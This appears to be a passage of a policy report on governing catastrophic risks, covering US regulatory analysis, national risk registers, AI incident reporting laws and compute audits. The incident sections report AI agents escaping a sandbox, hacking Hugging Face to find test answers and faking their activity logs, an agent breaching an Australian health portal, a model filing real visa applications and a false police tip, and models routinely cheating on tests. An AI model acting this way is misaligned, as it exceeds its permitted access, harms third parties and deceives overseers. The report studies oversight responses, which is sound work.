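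OIRA has done similar things on a smaller scale. Under George W. Bush, it sent a dozen public "prompt letters" to ask agencies to consider particular actions. In the most successful one, it asked the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with labels for trans fats. Under Barack Obama, OIRA told agencies to re-examine their existing rules, and they found several hundred changes that were expected to save billions of dollars.

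These precedents suggest that OIRA can start work, but the trans-fat letter went to an agency that already had power over food labels. There is no obvious agency to send a letter about DNA screening to. For risks that no agency is responsible for, the review could only send a recommendation to Congress, which would still be useful because it would give legislators an official estimate to debate. Livermore also warns that OIRA is already short of staff and would need more money, and that such a review might divert agencies from more valuable work.

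Phillips-Robins would have the agencies do more of the work. Each would send OIRA a yearly Catastrophic and Existential Risk Plan, with expert estimates of how likely and how large the threats in its field are, and proposals for reducing them. Publishing the plans would let Congress and the press ask why an agency had done nothing. But agencies would have to cover these risks only where relevant, so an agency could leave out a risk it considered another agency's responsibility. Annual reports can also become routine. Phillips-Robins notes that agencies already have to hold yearly planning meetings and send their plans to OIRA, with little practical effect. A direct order from Congress seems more effective, since about a third of agency rules come from explicit legal requirements.

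Neither proposal became policy. LawAI, the institute that published both essays, also asked the government to add catastrophic risks to its guidance on cost-benefit analysis (LawAI 2023). That option ended when the government restored the 2003 guidance in 2025.

### American regulatory analysis since 2025

The White House order that restored the old guidance, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), also introduced a ten-for-one requirement. Agencies must repeal ten rules for each new one, and the savings must at least cover the new rule's cost. In *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) object that this compares a rule's costs with the savings from repeals instead of with the rule's benefits. A rule that costs $10 million needs $10 million of savings from repeals whether its benefits are $142 million or zero.

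The new limit may be less of an obstacle to a cheap measure than it seems. The order exempts national security and homeland security rules, which could cover some protection against catastrophe. Offsets are also plentiful. In July 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* reported that agencies had already completed 752 deregulatory actions that fiscal year. An agency determined to issue a $10 million rule could probably find the savings to offset it. The limit is likely to have a stronger effect on what agency staff think their superiors want.

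Other changes affect the analysis itself. An October 2025 memo cut OIRA's time for reviewing deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28, or 14 for rules that an agency considers plainly unlawful. The memo also lets agencies leave some benefits of deregulation unquantified, such as greater private freedom (Shapiro 2025, *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*). In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of its air pollution rules because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Estimates for global catastrophes are far more uncertain, so an agency that applied this standard consistently could never put a money value on protection against them.

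That decision had a smaller legal effect than the headlines suggested. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the Clean Air Act mostly requires the agency to set standards without weighing industry's costs against the monetary value of health. The 1993 order requiring cost-benefit analysis also remains in force. OIRA now reviews rules from agencies that used to be independent of the White House, so it would review a new solar storm rule from FERC.

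Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, expect courts to make such analysis more important. Graham ran OIRA when it sent the prompt letters. Judges have struck down several rules whose benefits did not reasonably justify their costs, and in 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Both trends subject the rules that agencies issue to closer review, but neither pushes agencies to write rules they otherwise wouldn't. The 2024 decision also makes it riskier for an agency to stretch an old law to cover a new danger, so more depends on Congress.

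### What national risk registers leave out

Some governments use a national risk register to notice dangers that no department is responsible for. The register lists possible emergencies and scores each by its likelihood and impact. Britain has published one since 2008. Officials describe a "reasonable worst case" for each risk, and in the 2023 edition they scored it from 1 to 5 on both scales.

The lowest likelihood score covers any chance below 0.2%, and the highest covers any chance above 25%. The chance is measured over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for attacks. The government used two years for everything until the Royal Academy of Engineering and others criticised it. Even five years is too short to show how small yearly risks add up. A disaster with a 0.03% chance of happening each year has a 0.15% chance over five years, so it gets the lowest score,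 although its chance over an 80-year life is 2.4%.

The impact scale has a similar limit, because the top score for deaths starts at just over 1,000. An accident that would kill 1,100 people in Britain gets the same impact score as a global catastrophe that would kill 38 million there, more than half the population. If each has a 0.1% chance of happening within five years, their likelihood scores also match, but the expected number of deaths is about one for the accident and 38,000 for the catastrophe. This does little harm if officials use the register only to plan for emergencies, since the highest score is already reason enough to prepare, but it is a serious fault if they use it to decide how much to spend on prevention.

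The register includes very large disasters, such as a pandemic that causes up to 840,000 British deaths, but it is weaker on dangers without a precedent or a clear beginning. The 2023 edition treats AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, a long-term trend that officials assess outside the scoring system. This approach suits gradual effects on jobs better than a sudden loss of control.

Listing a risk doesn't guarantee that the government will prepare for it. Pandemic influenza had one of the highest scores for more than a decade before COVID-19, and Britain was still unready. The official inquiry into the pandemic concluded in 2024 that planners had relied too heavily on a single influenza scenario and had thought too little about how to stop a disease from spreading.

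New Zealand keeps its full risk register secret and publishes only an outline. Two researchers there, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, argued in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2023 that such registers leave out almost all the largest risks. Using example risks, they showed that the ranking changes with the time horizon, the discount rate and the choice of scenario. Even when they counted only people alive at the time and discounted heavily, the missing catastrophes looked important enough to include.

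New Zealand could do a lot to survive a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, even if a country of 5 million can't prevent one. It grows far more food than it eats. Its weakness is its dependence on imports, including all of its refined fuel since its only refinery closed in 2022. The government knew about this dependence decades ago. In 1987 the New Zealand Planning Council, an official advisory body, published a study of how the country would cope after such a war. Compensation from France for the bombing of the ship Rainbow Warrior paid for the study. The government abolished the council in 1991, and no agency was responsible for the subject after that.

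### The American law of 2022

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act directly tests whether a legal duty to assess these risks leads to action. An earlier Senate bill would have created a multi-agency task force to study the problem, according to FAS's *Global Risk*. The version Congress passed in December 2022 gave the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, and required them to consult 16 other parts of the government, from NASA to the Treasury.

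The U.S. Code required them to send Congress a report within a year, with expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, the likelihood and consequences of particular threats, and a forecast for the next decade. They also had to supplement each of the government's main emergency plans with a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe. FEMA then had to test the strategy in an exercise, and Congress was to receive recommendations for improving readiness.

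Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) wrote the assessment at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. It covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. RAND said in its newsletter that overall risk had risen and would probably keep rising over the coming decade, though not for supervolcanoes or impacts from space. According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), the assessment was published around the end of October 2024, ten months after the deadline for the report to Congress.

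That part of the law worked, if slowly. But as of late 2026, FEMA does not appear to have published the civilian strategy or announced the exercise, though some of the work may be happening out of public view. The wording of the law helps to explain this. It set a deadline for the report but not for the strategy. The U.S. Code requires the exercise within a year of the strategy's completion, so the exercise has no deadline until the strategy is finished.

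FEMA also lost more than 4,300 employees in the 2025 fiscal year, 55% more than the year before, and it withdrew its strategic plan, according to GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress. In May 2026 an official council recommended that states and local governments lead the response to disasters, with the federal government supporting them, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026). That may work for a hurricane, but states can't help one another much in a disaster that hits all of them at once. The council also asked for standards for catastrophic planning and exercises.

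A fully staffed FEMA might have finished the strategy, but the law would still have prevented very little. It requires estimates of risk, ideas for improving those estimates, and plans for feeding and sheltering survivors. It does not require officials to propose a mitigation measure, compare its cost with its benefit, or explain why they rejected it. The next assessment isn't due until 2033, a reasonable interval for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI. The Act is therefore good evidence that agencies produce reports when the law sets a deadline for them, but it is a poor test of what would happen if Congress required action just as clearly.

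### Institutions that kept working

An office that can only give advice is easy to close. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, gave it the right to comment on bills, and let it lapse when the commissioner's term ended in 2006.

The Dutch flood prevention system has lasted much longer. After a sea flood killed 1,836 people in 1953, the Netherlands built large barriers and set strict safety standards for its dikes. Today the law limits the chance that a flood defence fails, so that nobody behind one should face a yearly risk of death above 1 in 100,000. Local water authorities raise their own taxes, inspectors assess the main defences every 12 years, and a government commissioner proposes a programme each year, which a dedicated fund pays for.

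The sea hasn't broken through the main defences since 1953, but this is weak evidence that the system works, because one that failed on average once a century would have had a 48% chance of lasting as long. The inspections are better evidence, because they find dikes that fall short of the standard, which the authorities then have to strengthen. The Dutch had a terrible flood to learn from, so their success doesn't show that a country can build such a system before its first disaster.

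Finland is a closer comparison for rare catastrophes. Its National Emergency Supply Agency keeps reserves of fuel, grain and medical equipment. A levy on energy pays for them, so the agency doesn't depend on a yearly budget vote. In March 2020 it opened its stores of protective masks while other countries were competing to buy them. The American national stockpile had handed out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and successive governments and Congresses never funded replacements for most of them. The Finnish agency also made mistakes, and its head lost his job after it bought unsuitable masks from China. Money set aside in advance probably explains part of the difference. Finland's long border with Russia may also explain part of it, because it gives Finnish voters a reason that Americans lack for funding stockpiles.

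## Incident reporting for AI

AI incident reporting covers near misses as well as actual harm. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), officials and companies can use the reports to prevent repeat incidents, spot new dangers and learn which safeguards work, and insurers can use them to estimate risks.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters. Suppose one kind of AI failure causes a serious accident every ten years, with 100 near misses for each accident. If the danger doubled, an authority that hears only about accidents would need decades to notice, while one that also hears about near misses would see them rise from about 10 a year to about 20. This works only if near misses and accidents have similar causes, so somebody has to investigate at least some of them to check.

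### The warning before TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. A controller cleared it for the approach, and the crew took this to mean they could safely descend to 1,800 feet. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

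The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to avoid it, because the agency reading their reports could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts remove identifying details and send out alerts about hazards. The FAA doesn't fine or suspend pilots for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have since filed more than 2 million reports.

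Airlines must report accidents through a separate system to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates independently of the FAA. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, proposes a similar combination for AI, with compulsory and voluntary reports, a channel for the public and an independent investigator.

AI incident reporting can't copy aviation's voluntary reporting system exactly. So many pilots fly similar aircraft along the same routes that NASA can make a report anonymous by removing the name and still keep the lesson. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a detailed report about an unreleased model would often reveal which company wrote it.

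### Three incidents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and worked their way to a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

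The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face stopped it without outside help and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own agents. More details came out in August. OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had coordinated through message boards (Fortune, 2026). An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

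In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar column by a security executive. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

Anthropic's case was less serious and stranger. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic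 itself reported these incidents to the authorities.

### From detection to shared lessons

The hardest part of writing a reporting rule is defining what counts as an incident. A definition that requires an injury misses the visa applications, but if the definition covers every unexpected action by a model, the authority will receive far more reports than its staff can read.

Someone then has to notice the incident. Hugging Face saw the intrusion in its own systems before OpenAI connected it to a test. Reporting deadlines usually run from discovery, so a company with poor monitoring can report very late and still comply. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip that went to the Philadelphia police on July 18, so a shorter deadline wouldn't have helped the police much.

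The deadline also can't stop an attack that lasts a few hours, though it can speed up the warning to other possible victims. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests that the law could require a simple notice first and a full account later when early reporting would distract engineers from containing the problem.

The authority then sorts the reports, a step known as triage. Police or security agencies may need to respond the same day to stolen model weights or an attack in progress. An unexplained failure needs an investigation, while a familiar and harmless one may only need to be counted.

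An investigation should establish how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, whether there were earlier warnings, and how quickly staff reacted. A voluntary investigation can be honest and still omit what would embarrass the company most. The METR and Redwood investigation covered only some of these questions. OpenAI gave the investigators access to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards or its response had worked. Members of Congress also had trouble getting answers. Rep. Casar's office had to write to Anthropic a second time to ask whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before July 23, because the company's first reply hadn't addressed the question.

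The developer then has to correct the fault, and someone should check the repair before the agents resume work. Finally, other developers need to hear about the fault. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes a formal notice to an authority from the continuing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments, which is the kind of channel United's warning needed.

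Sharing information about an incident doesn't always prevent a similar one. In April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from an isolated system, as a researcher had challenged it to do, and then reached the wider internet, which nobody had asked it to do. By late July this incident was public, but OpenAI's own sandbox had failed anyway.

### What reporting would cost

After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024, he convened an expert group to advise California. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended that developers be required to report incidents and that users be able to report them voluntarily. The report treated this as a low-cost way to gather evidence. Developers already monitor their models, so most of the extra work is writing up what they find.

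The US government has estimated the cost of reporting ordinary cyber incidents. In 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed that operators of American critical infrastructure report serious incidents within 72 hours. It expected the rule to cover about 316,000 organisations and produce about 210,000 reports over 11 years. It estimated the cost at $2.6 billion, or about $12,000 per report, with industry paying $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion. This includes the cost of the time that organisations with nothing to report would spend reading the rule.

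AI would involve far fewer reports. The TechRadar column counts more than 80 incidents that came to light between July and October 2026, including about 30 that four developers disclosed. At that pace there would be about 240 a year, costing about $3 million at CISA's average. Even if just four companies split the cost equally, each would pay $750,000, or 0.15% of $500 million, the yearly revenue at which California classes a developer as large. AI incidents may take much longer to reconstruct than ordinary hacks, but even at ten times the cost, the total would be $30 million a year.

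At the current American value of a statistical life, a system that costs $3 million a year pays for itself if it prevents one American death, or equivalent damage, every five years. A system that costs $30 million a year would have to prevent about two deaths a year. Officials could eventually check whether a system had met these thresholds, which they could not do for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

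The estimate covers only reporting, not what may follow. A thorough investigation costs more, and delaying a new model costs more still. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards. A company might therefore resist a cheap reporting duty because it fears what officials will ask for after reading the report.

### The rules in late 2026

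The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm.

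California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under the law, an incident report must include little more than the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, why the incident qualifies for reporting, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text published by the legal site Counsel Stack. The reports are exempt from public records requests. Before the bill passed, legislators weakened it by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, and by dropping a requirement for independent audits, according to a committee of the California State Assembly.

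New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has occurred, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A new state office will receive the reports and can ask for more information through new rules. Illinois has passed SB 315, which uses the same definition of an incident.

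Congress has passed nothing comparable. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act (announced in the Gladewater Mirror, a Texas newspaper). Under the bill, the Department of Commerce would choose which models to cover, and their developers would report incidents to the department. A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, also includes incident reporting.

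After Anthropic's disclosures in October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must report incidents immediately and repair any harm. It warned that the government would not tolerate late reports but named no penalties, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, is designing a process for companies to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues".

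| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious cyber breaches (in the code) | 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only as background to a serious incident |
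| California's SB 53 | Injury or death from tampering with model weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Only some deception |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Only some deception |
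| Moran's bill | Evading oversight or resisting shutdown; theft of weights; dangerous capabilities; ability to speed up AI development | 7 days | None announced | Yes, for the listed dangers |
| White House demand | Incidents involving the developer's models | Immediately | None announced | Not settled |

The state laws require a developer to report the theft of its model weights only if someone is hurt or the theft leads to a catastrophe. This is a surprising omission, because a warning at the time of the theft may be the last chance to prevent that harm.

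More general laws fill some of the gaps. According to an explainer from the broadcaster CNA, listed companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. Neither rule covers alarming AI behaviour in a test that exposes no data and costs investors nothing.

In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for AI incident response. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine the operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The practices also define near misses and offer channels for reporting them. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the recommended steps include confirming containment before agents resume work.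 The definition of a control incident is better than any in the state laws, but the practices are voluntary.

### Applying the rules to the three incidents

OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara. The EU AI Act defines incidents in terms of serious harm, so it is debatable whether the Act alone required OpenAI to report the breach. The code of practice has a category for cyber breaches, which fits this case better. Neither the Act nor the code requires an independent investigation or makes developers routinely share what they learn.

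In California, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. That category applies only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The episode must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

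KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Their reading seems closer to the law's wording. In July, they were unsure whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The later finding that agents faked their logs makes it much easier to argue that they were deceptive, but it came more than two weeks after California's official answered. The third condition remains doubtful because there is no agreement on how much a successful hack in a test raises the risk of mass deaths.

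The RAISE Act wasn't in force, and even if it had been, it would probably have given the same result because its definition matches California's. Moran's bill would probably have covered the breach as an attempt to evade human oversight, but only if the Department of Commerce had already designated the models. One of them was unreleased, so the department would have needed a way to know about it. The White House demand came three months later and would now apply to a similar attack, although it has no clear legal basis.

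The visa applications would fall outside the state laws, and probably outside the EU's rules too. They might not count as evading oversight under Moran's bill either, since the model seems to have been trying to finish its task. Hoefer thinks they fit the federal definition of a control incident. That definition is valuable because the same mistake on a form that moved money or released a prisoner could do serious damage.

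The Medicare breach shows another gap. American laws require developers to report incidents to American authorities, but the victim was an Australian agency. A developer could meet every deadline in the table without telling the organisation whose systems its agent had entered. The federal practices are also aimed at developers, which is the TechRadar column's main complaint about them.

### Missing data as a reason not to collect it

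When California considered its first AI safety bill in 2024, eight members of Congress from the state opposed it and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". There was little incident data to counter that view. The best-known public database recorded harms from AI products already in use and didn't track near misses. Officials don't require incident reports because the danger is unproven, but it remains unproven partly because nobody has to report the evidence.

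This criticism is only partly fair to the bill's opponents. The 2024 bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, and it is reasonable to want evidence before imposing expensive duties. Requiring companies to write a short report is different, because without such reports most of the missing evidence stays with the companies.

SB 53 has the same problem in its definition of an incident. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen, until someone has investigated. Yet the law requires a report only if those things are true. The Hugging Face case fits this pattern, since the strongest public evidence of deception came from an investigation that OpenAI had chosen to allow.

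The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state to publish its first yearly summary of reported incidents by January 1, 2027. Readers would learn almost nothing about how safe AI is from an empty summary, because the reporting threshold is so high that the summary could be empty whether developers had five near misses or 500. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible Assembly committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

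### GovAI's seven changes

The GovAI brief recommends that governments:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify what data developers must keep.
6. Test legal protections, called safe harbours, for companies that report early and candidly.
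7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would do the most for the least money, because they mainly change definitions. Together they would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the visa applications. Without a way to trace agents, victims may not know whom to ask for help. Rules on keeping data should also require developers to store logs where agents can't alter them, since some of OpenAI's agents faked theirs.

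Independent investigation is probably the most expensive item and the one companies are least likely to provide in full voluntarily. A government could limit the cost by choosing only a few cases a year to investigate. New York's new office can already ask for more information after an incident, but California's definition is in the statute, so the legislature would have to change it. OpenAI, which opposed the 2024 bill, now wants SB 53 strengthened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

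### Objections to wider reporting

Companies have a serious legal reason to write as little as possible in incident reports. A good report records what failed, who knew about it and when, and Hoefer notes that this would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. California exempts the reports from public records requests, which keeps them from journalists, but the law lets the state pass them to other agencies, and the state's attorney general is already investigating the OpenAI breach.

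*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, suggests safe harbours against liability that arises from taking part in reporting, and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. If a safe harbour removed all liability for a reported incident, a careless company could protect itself by filing a report and leave its victims without compensation. A narrower rule could stop courts from using the report as evidence but let victims prove their case in other ways. Aviation rules are similarly limited, protecting pilots who report honest mistakes but not those involved in crimes or accidents.

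Keeping the reports secure is a harder problem. A report about an escape may describe an unpatched flaw in software that thousands of companies use, and a collection of such reports would attract spies and criminals. SB 53 sensibly requires California to restrict access to reports about internal use, but Arnold and Llerena warn that some state laws also prevent officials from sharing those reports with people who could act on them. The authority could circulate a technical warning quickly and keep the company's full account confidential.

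The amount of over-reporting depends mostly on how the rule defines an incident. METR found in 2026 that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so a rule that covered every such attempt would flood the authority with trivial reports. At the pace implied by the TechRadar column, an authority would receive about five reports a week, which a small team could read. Developers could report common, minor failures as quarterly or yearly totals. However, a company that looks hard for problems will find more of them, so its totals may make it appear less safe than a rival that barely looks. Minimum standards for testing and monitoring would reduce the incentive not to look.

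At present, the strongest objection is that agencies can't use the reports. A state emergency office has little experience investigating AI agents, and Arnold and Llerena expect states to lack the resources and expertise for national security matters. Federal agencies have more of both. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to update its guidance, study reporting needs and bring specialists together, but these steps are preparation and don't set up a team to handle reports.

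The White House task force has until early February 2027, 120 days in all, to make its recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, has said it is considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Unless the president or Congress makes a permanent agency responsible for handling the reports and gives it enough staff, companies could soon have to report incidents immediately even though nobody has time to read the reports.

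## Audits of the computing power used for AI

The EU and California use training compute to decide which AI models fall under their strictest rules, including the duty to report incidents, and developers calculate that compute themselves. A full outside audit would establish whether a declared training run used the stated amount of compute, whether the developer had left a large run undeclared, and how it used the rest of its compute.

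### Counting the operations in a training run

Developers train large models on thousands of specialised chips at once. A modern AI chip can perform around 10^15 operations per second, but it often has to wait for data, so a run may use only about 40% of that speed. Engineers call this share utilisation. For a 30-day run (2.59 million seconds) on 10,000 chips, the total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.59 million ≈ 10^25 FLOP.

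With 100,000 chips, it is about 10^26.

An auditor can get another estimate from the model itself. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the usual formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that the model uses at each step, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to improve it takes about four. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, again about 10^25. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% less than a more detailed calculation.

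Neither method is exact. If utilisation was 35% instead of 40%, the 10,000-chip run used 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. When analysts have to guess some of the inputs, the two estimates can differ by a factor of two. Audits are therefore much better at catching large misstatements than at determining whether a run close to the threshold exceeded it. Erben and colleagues suggest allowing a margin of error.

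The law also has to specify which computing counts. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and may generate 100 answers and keep only one. Erben and colleagues would count all the computing that directly adjusts the released model's parameters, but would treat producing general-purpose training data as a separate activity. This rule is simpler to apply than tracing every piece of data to its source, but it leaves out computing that can make a model more capable.

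### Checking a declared run

The simplest check uses the developer's own records. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates, so that a regulator can compare them with each other and with the electricity the run used. Suppose each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The 10,000-chip run would then use about 10 gigawatt-hours. If the meter showed 30 gigawatt-hours, the developer would have to explain how its chips used the other 20.

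Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap between the two estimates as evidence that a company had broken the rules. That is a wide margin, since the American threshold of 10^26 is only ten times the European one. A company could also falsify all its figures consistently, and comparing them would not reveal it.

Cloud providers can supply independent evidence of how much computing power a developer uses. Many developers rent their chips from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which already record usage for billing. These records show how many chips a customer had, how fast the connections between them were and how long the customer used them. Tens of thousands of closely connected chips, in use for weeks, suggest a large training run. Multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the time and a typical utilisation rate gives a rough upper limit on the run's size. This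 evidence is weaker when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, as at Google.

An auditor who visits the developer can read the original logs and question the staff who planned the run. Erben and colleagues recommend asking for averages and total running time instead of individual chip logs, because some hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Employees can also report that figures are false, and EU law already protects them from retaliation if they do.

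### Looking for undeclared runs

Showing that a company has declared everything is harder, because the auditor doesn't know where to look. Regulators could require cloud providers to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, as banks must identify customers to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also list all the large clusters, using company announcements, chip sales, power use and satellite images. Meta, for instance, announced that it was buying 350,000 advanced chips. Such a list would show who could have carried out a large run, but not whether they did.

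Auditing is easier for now because few companies have enough chips. But about three quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, so European regulators would need help from other governments. A determined developer could also split its work among suppliers so that none of them saw all of it.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines the harder problem of governments that don't trust one another. It concludes that governments can't yet verify that others are following rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Satellites can show a data centre and its power supply, but reveal little about the calculations inside. One scheme would therefore install special-purpose hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, to run checks without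 revealing secrets.

The study's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. One, for example, is that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would make a list of large clusters much less useful. A regulator dealing with companies in its own country has an easier task, because it can demand documents, enter buildings and punish false statements. Governments can therefore start auditing records at home without waiting for the new hardware.

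| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Usable in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's records | Whether the figures for chips, model size and electricity agree | A company can falsify them consistently | Yes |
| Cloud-provider records | An upper limit on a customer's run | Little independence if the developer owns the cloud | Technically yes, but legal access is uncertain |
| Lists of chips, clusters and power use | Who could carry out a large run | Doesn't show what the chips did | Partly |
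| Model's test results | Whether a model performs unusually well for its reported compute | Efficient training looks like under-reporting | Only as a reason to ask questions |
| On-site checks | Original logs and staff's explanations | The company has to reveal secrets to the auditor | Yes, with consent or a legal power |
| Activity logs built into chips | Declared and undeclared runs | Needs new technology and worldwide cooperation | No |

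### What the compute was for

Busy chips may be training a new model, answering customers' questions or testing an old model for dangerous behaviour. Knowing which they are doing matters most when a company promises to slow down. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin.

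An auditor with access to the cluster's records could confirm when the run began. Confirming that Anthropic had slowed down would be harder, because its smaller experiments continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build more capable ones, but safety work is exempt and the company decides what qualifies.

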